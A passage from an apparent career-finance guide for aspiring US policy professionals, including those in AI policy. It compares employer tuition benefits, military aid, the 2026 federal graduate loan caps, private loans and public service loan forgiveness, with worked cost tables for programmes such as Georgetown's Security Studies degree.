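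In 2026 an employer can pay up to $5,250 towards an employee's education without the employee owing tax on it. This annual limit rises with inflation from 2027. Many employers pay no more than the tax-free limit. Some large defence contractors and consultancies pay around $10,000 a year, and a few consultancies cover a whole MBA for staff who promise to return, though they are less likely to cover a policy master's.

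Universities may waive most of the tuition for their own staff. For a graduate degree, the part of the waiver above $5,250 normally counts as taxable pay. It can be exempt if the course improves skills that the employee's current job requires and doesn't qualify them for a new profession, so it's worth asking the payroll office before enrolling. Graduate teaching and research assistants have a separate exemption.

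Suppose a research analyst at Georgetown earns $60,000 and takes the Security Studies degree in the evening, two courses a term for three years. A job like this can be in AI policy, for example at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The degree costs $88,300 at the 2023–24 price. Three academic years starting in autumn 2027 span four calendar years, so the analyst can use the tax-free allowance four times, for a total of $21,000.

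The table compares three levels of employer support, assuming that the allowance stays at $5,250, the analyst pays 33% tax on anything above it, and the waiver is 90%. Georgetown's staff benefits office can give the actual waiver percentage.

| Employer pays | Total from employer | Extra tax | Cost to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,250 a year | $21,000 | $0 | $67,300 |
| $10,000 a year | $40,000 | $6,270 | $54,570 |
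| 90% of tuition | $79,470 | $19,295 | $28,125 |

With the 90% waiver, the analyst gives up no pay and spends about $28,000 over three years. By the same measure, Princeton's free master's leaves a student $50,000 worse off, because its stipend doesn't replace a salary. So for someone who can get such a job, the staff benefit may be better than the most generous scholarship. The main drawback is the workload of two evening courses on top of a full-time job.

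Employers often require staff who leave soon after a course to repay some of the tuition. Commonly, they must repay what the employer paid in the one or two years before they left. Under a one-year rule, an analyst who resigned right after graduating would owe about $26,500, and one who stayed another year would owe nothing. Before enrolling, employees should ask whether the rule also applies to layoffs and whether the amount owed falls each month.

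Federal agencies can also pay for degrees that meet their needs, but the money depends on each office's training budget. The work obligation is also longer, since federal law generally requires employees to stay for at least three times the length of the training. Evening students should ask how the agency counts part-time study, because a three-year program would require nine years of service if the agency counts calendar years.

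### Military benefits

Veterans have usually done their service before the degree begins. For people with at least three years of qualifying active duty, the Post-9/11 GI Bill provides a housing allowance and pays full in-state tuition at public universities, or up to about $30,000 a year at private ones. At Georgetown's 2023–24 price, the private-university limit would leave a Security Studies student about $14,000 a year short. The Yellow Ribbon Program, in which universities and the government share costs above the limit, may cover some or all of the difference.

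Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy has a fund for veterans, serving personnel and other students with military connections, described in the school's *Newmark Scholars represent the U.S. Army, Navy and Air Force*. People still in the military can also get tuition assistance, typically up to $250 per credit and $4,500 a year. Georgetown's Security Studies degree costs about $2,450 per credit, so the assistance covers a much larger share of tuition at a cheaper university. Officers who use tuition assistance usually have to serve longer.

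### The British Civil Service

In Britain, people who want to work in government have less need to pay for a master's before they start. The Civil Service's main graduate scheme, the Fast Stream, takes people with bachelor's degrees and pays them a salary while they train. Some departments later pay for further study, and the Government Economic Service has sponsored master's degrees for some of its economists. Departments may ask for part of the money back from people who leave early.

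British tax rules are also more generous. Employees owe no income tax on work-related training that their employer funds, with no annual limit like the American $5,250. A British graduate interested in technology policy can therefore reasonably apply for government jobs first and look into a funded degree after joining. An American can do the same, but is more likely to find that the next job requires the degree.

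## Federal loans, borrowing caps and loan forgiveness

Until July 2026, a federal loan called Grad PLUS let most American graduate students borrow up to the full cost of attendance (tuition plus the school's estimate of living costs), minus other aid. The 80,000 Hours and Horizon guides date from that period.

On 1 July 2026 the government closed Grad PLUS to new borrowers. They can still take a smaller federal loan, the Direct Unsubsidized Loan, which builds up interest from the day the school receives the money. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Student Loan Program Changes to Take Effect on July 1* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives these limits:

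| Type of student | Most they can borrow per year | Most they can borrow in total |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate (policy master's, most PhDs) | $20,500 | $100,000 |
| Professional (JD, medicine and some others) | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Undergraduate loans don't count towards these totals, but they do count towards a new lifetime limit of $257,500, as do loans the borrower has already repaid. Universities may also set lower limits for particular programmes, so applicants should ask whether their programme has one.

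Students who had enrolled and taken a federal loan for their programme by 30 June 2026 can keep borrowing under the old rules for up to three academic years. This exception doesn't help anyone applying this winter, and George Washington University's *Graduate Financial Aid Is Changing in 2026* (2026) warns that students will probably lose it if they take leave, transfer or change programme.

### Why law counts as professional and public policy doesn't

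Congress took its definition of a professional degree from an existing regulation, which gives ten examples, including law, medicine and theology. The Department of Education's *Reimagining and Improving Student Education Federal Student Loan Program Final Regulations* (2026) concludes that the department has no power to remove any of the ten. The law degree (JD) will therefore keep its higher cap unless Congress changes the law.

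NASPAA (2026), an association of public policy and public administration schools, encouraged its members to comment on the draft rule, which did not count their degrees as professional degrees. The department kept them out. Under its test, a professional degree must complete the academic requirements for starting a profession, demand more skill than a bachelor's degree, and lead to work that generally requires a licence. The department replied that people can enter public policy without a licence or any degree. Some commenters pointed out that clergy don't need a licence either, but theology is among the ten examples of professional degrees that Congress adopted.

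On 24 June 2026 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, suspended part of the department's definition of a professional degree. According to ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump plan that would limit graduate student loans in nursing* (2026), she objected that officials had added stricter requirements without authority from Congress, including one that graduates work without another profession's supervision. The borrowing caps stayed in force. Five days later the department published a temporary list of 29 professional degrees in Federal Student Aid's *Update to List of Professional Degree Programs Due to Court Order* (2026). The list includes law and adds nursing and physical therapy, but has no degree in public policy, public administration, international affairs or security studies.

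Even if the health-care groups that sued won completely, policy students probably wouldn't benefit. The licence requirement is also in the older definition that Congress adopted, so it would still apply without the department's additions.

The department's final brief in the case was due on 4 December 2026, according to the *Professional Degree Program Definition Timeline* (2026) from NASFAA, the association of university financial aid officers. The timeline gives no date for a ruling. In May, a coalition of states filed a separate suit that also challenges the limits on the exception for enrolled students.

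A higher cap for policy degrees is more likely to come from Congress. On 17 November, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Jeff Merkley introduced a bill to add certain graduate degrees to the definition (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *GILLIBRAND, MERKLEY INTRODUCE LEGISLATION TO ADDRESS REPUBLICAN CUTS*, 2026). Policy students should check whether the bill names their degree, and should budget for $20,500 a year unless a change passes.

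A joint JD and policy master's may qualify for the higher cap. In November 2025, the officials and outside negotiators drafting the rule settled on a threshold of 50% of credit hours for treating a dual-degree student as a professional student, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Detailed Provisions From Nov. RISE Neg Reg Committee* (2025). A student in a four-year joint program with enough law credits could then borrow $200,000 in federal loans. Applicants should confirm this with the financial aid office before choosing a joint degree for the higher cap.

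### How much the loans leave uncovered

The table adds each programme's tuition to the $35,000 in annual living costs assumed earlier. It uses the same 2023–24 prices, with about $70,000 a year for an expensive law school, and assumes no grants or earnings.

| Programme | Full cost per year | Federal loan per year | Gap per year | Gap over the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Mason, Biodefense (Virginia residents) | $51,375 | $20,500 | $30,875 | $61,750 |
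| Georgetown, Security Studies | $79,150 | $20,500 | $58,650 | $117,300 |
| Harvard, Master in Public Policy | $92,660 | $20,500 | $72,160 | $144,320 |
| Expensive law school, JD | $105,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 | $165,000 |

At Georgetown, the federal loan covers less than half of tuition and leaves nothing for rent. A law student's gap is slightly smaller each year but lasts a year longer. Because the caps don't rise with tuition, these gaps will probably widen by autumn 2027.

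A Georgetown student could once have borrowed the whole $158,300 from the government and left repayment until after graduation. Now the same student has to find $117,300 of that elsewhere before finishing. Merit aid is therefore more valuable than when the guides were published, and the funded places at Princeton and Yale are the obvious first applications for anyone without savings.

### Working while studying

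Part-time students used to get the same federal loan as full-time students if they studied at least half-time. The government now reduces the loan in proportion to the course load. At a school where nine credits a term is full-time, someone taking six can borrow two-thirds of $20,500, or about $13,670 a year. Someone taking only one three-credit course is below half-time and would normally get no federal loan.

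This changes little for students who follow the common advice to work in Washington during the degree, if they work full time and take evening classes. A full-time student finishes Georgetown's 36-credit Security Studies degree in two years, while an evening student who takes six credits a term needs three. Both can borrow a total of $41,000, which covers about 46% of tuition.

The evening student also has a salary. At the 2023–24 price, that student pays about $29,400 a year in tuition and has to find about $15,800 after the loan. A $60,000 salary might leave $48,000 after tax and $13,000 after living costs. That leaves a gap of $2,800, which the tax-free $5,250 in employer tuition assistance would more than cover. A full-time student without a job has to find $58,650 a year.

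The reduction does more harm to people who work half-time and need the loan for rent. A student who keeps a full course load and earns $30,000 (perhaps $25,500 after tax) still gets the full $20,500, but their budget remains about $33,150 a year short. Dropping one of three courses to work more hours would cut the loan by about $6,830 a year. The school bases the loan amount on the student's enrolment on the day it checks eligibility for each payment, so students should talk to the aid office before changing their course load.

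### Private loans

Banks and other private lenders can fill the gap, but their loans are harder to get, can have variable rates, and lack the income-based repayment and forgiveness that come with federal loans (Jackson, 2026, *New Loan Limits Threaten Graduate Education Access and Affordability*). Many lenders are also wary of fields that may not lead to high earnings (Krupnick, 2026, *Nowhere to turn*). Krupnick was writing mainly about health care, but a policy master's may not lead to high earnings either. Lenders have more reason to lend to a student at a leading law school, who can go to a corporate firm if public service doesn't work out.

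Suppose a Georgetown student borrows the whole $117,300 gap at an illustrative 10% and repays it over fifteen years. The payments would be about $1,260 a month, not counting the interest that builds up during the degree. A graduate earning $70,000 who also paid $350 a month on federal loans would spend 28% of gross pay on debt.

Few people could take a junior job in Congress on those terms. Someone who needs a six-figure private loan for a policy master's should usually choose a cheaper programme, study in the evening, or wait. This doesn't apply to someone who needs a private loan only for the last few thousand dollars. Applicants can ask lenders for quotes before accepting a place.

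### Repaying federal loans

People who first borrow after 1 July 2026 can choose between two repayment plans. The Tiered Standard plan has fixed monthly payments for 10 to 25 years, depending on the amount owed. The Repayment Assistance Plan bases payments on income.

Under the Repayment Assistance Plan, borrowers pay a percentage of their whole adjusted gross income, which is roughly equal to salary for someone with no other income. The rate rises by one percentage point with each $10,000 of income and reaches 10% above $100,000. Someone earning $70,000 pays 6%, or $350 a month, while someone earning $71,000 pays 7%, or about $414. Each dependant lowers the monthly payment by $50, to a minimum of $10.

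The government cancels any interest that an on-time payment doesn't cover. It also makes sure the debt falls by up to $50 a month, so the balance won't grow if the borrower keeps paying. The government forgives anything left after 30 years of payments.

Public Service Loan Forgiveness cancels the remaining balance after 120 qualifying monthly payments made while the borrower works full-time for a government or a qualifying nonprofit. The payments don't have to be consecutive.

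### Can a student borrow now and count on forgiveness?

Relying on loan forgiveness works only if the loans are federal, the repayment plan qualifies, the borrower spends ten years with qualifying employers, and the rules stay in place that long.

The caps have weakened loan forgiveness most for policy students. Before July 2026, all of a Georgetown student's $158,300 could have been federal debt and therefore eligible for forgiveness. Now only $41,000 can be, about a quarter of the total. For the JD student, the share is about 48%. The government won't forgive private loans, however long the borrower works in public service.

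Choosing the right repayment plan is simple, but borrowers can easily overlook it. Those who don't pick a plan are placed on Tiered Standard, and payments under that plan don't count towards forgiveness. Someone who spent two years on it by mistake would have to work two extra years in public service. Months when a borrower on the Repayment Assistance Plan pauses payments don't count either.

People in this field may move between government, think tanks and companies during the ten years of payments that forgiveness requires, and not all of those jobs count. Federal, state and local government jobs qualify, including those in Congress, as do jobs at most charities, including many think tanks. Jobs at AI companies, consultancies and defence contractors don't qualify, and those at lobbying groups often don't, even when the group is a nonprofit. A placement fellow should check which organisation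 will be their legal employer. Because the payments don't have to be consecutive, two years at an AI company would delay forgiveness without cancelling earlier progress, though the higher salary would also mean higher payments.

Whether the rules will last is the hardest part to judge, because someone who starts a master's in autumn 2027 would make the 120th payment near the end of 2039 at the earliest. In 2025 the Trump administration wrote a rule that would have let the education secretary exclude employers whose work has a "substantial illegal purpose". Critics feared it would punish organisations the administration disliked. Federal judges in Massachusetts and Washington ruled against it in June 2026, just before it was due to take effect, and the administration dropped its appeals on 21 October, according to ABC News' *Trump administration drops legal fight to overhaul student loan forgiveness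 program* (2026).

That removes the most immediate threat, but Congress could still narrow the programme to reduce its cost. Holt (2025), a negotiator on the new loan rules, argued in a memo that almost all the potential cost of higher caps for high-earning fields would come from borrowers who get public service forgiveness. Changes to student loans often don't apply to people who have already borrowed, but borrowers on several older repayment plans must leave them by 2028.

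Some older advice also warns that the government approves fewer than 3% of forgiveness applications. That figure comes from the programme's early years, when many applicants had the wrong type of loan or hadn't yet made ten years of payments. The programme has now cancelled loans for more than 1 million people, though that total isn't an approval rate, and many of those people benefited from temporary waivers that have since ended. Borrowers can catch mistakes while there is time to fix them by certifying their employment every year and checking the official payment count.

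### What forgiveness is worth

Two hypothetical students borrow the federal maximum, one $41,000 for a two-year policy master's and the other $150,000 for a JD. Each then starts a government job at $70,000, roughly a GS-9 salary in Washington, and gets a 4% raise every year. Both choose the Repayment Assistance Plan and have no dependants.

The government charged graduate students 7.94% interest on loans made in 2025–26 and resets the rate for new loans each summer, so the calculation uses 8%. The calculation adds the interest from the study period to the debt when payments begin, six months after graduation.

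| | Policy master's | JD |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed | $41,000 | $150,000 |
| Owed when payments begin | $45,900 | $174,000 |
| Paid over ten years | $66,400 | $66,400 |
| Forgiven after ten years | $5,800 | $168,000 |
| Still owed by someone who leaves public service after five years | $36,200 | $171,000 |

The two graduates pay the same amount because their payments depend on income, not debt. The lawyer borrows $109,000 more in federal loans but pays nothing extra, provided they stay for the full ten years. Someone who leaves halfway owes $171,000, which is more than the original loan.

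For the master's graduate, forgiveness is worth little and depends heavily on whether they are promoted. If their salary stayed at $70,000 for ten years, the government would forgive about $37,800. If they were promoted to a salary of about $120,000 by the fourth year, they would repay the whole loan in under seven years, leaving nothing to forgive. A policy student should therefore plan to repay the federal loan without counting on forgiveness.

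Loan forgiveness can matter more to a future government lawyer, but it isn't a good reason to choose a JD over a policy master's. The federal loan covers less than half the cost of an expensive law school, and a private loan for the rest could easily cost more each month than the federal one.

### Help from employers and law schools

Some employers help repay student loans. Federal agencies can pay up to $10,000 a year per employee, and $60,000 in total, in return for at least three years of service. House and Senate offices have their own repayment programs. In both cases, the money depends on the office's budget and priorities, so a candidate should ask about it when negotiating an offer. Payments above $5,250 a year normally count as taxable pay, and employer tuition assistance counts toward the same limit.

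This help is more useful to the policy graduate in the example than to the lawyer. Receiving $10,000 a year for three years would pay off about two-thirds of the policy graduate's $45,900 debt. For the lawyer, most of the money would reduce a balance that the government was going to forgive anyway, so the lawyer would benefit only from any monthly payments it replaces. Agencies can't use their scheme for private loans, which both graduates may need the most help repaying.

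Many law schools offer loan repayment assistance to graduates who take public-interest or government jobs with modest salaries. Policy schools do so less often. The school typically covers some or all of a graduate's monthly loan payments while the graduate's income stays below a limit. This help is often itself a loan, which the school forgives after a period of qualifying work. Schools have commonly designed these programs to work alongside federal forgiveness, so that the school helps with payments for ten years and the government then cancels the remaining debt. A graduate whose loans are all federal might pay very little under this arrangement.

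That arrangement is much less secure now that a law student may also need private loans. Some schools' schemes cover only federal debt, while others include private loans for tuition and living costs, sometimes up to a limit. Applicants should get the current terms in writing, because a description from before July 2026 may assume that students can still use Grad PLUS. They may also want to ask what income limit applies, whether a spouse's income counts, and whether think tank jobs qualify.

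If the school's scheme covers private loans, that coverage could be worth more than a scholarship. A graduate who borrowed the full $165,000 gap at 10% would owe about $1,770 a month for fifteen years. If the scheme excludes that debt, the graduate could barely afford to take a $70,000 government job and may have to spend several years at a corporate firm first.
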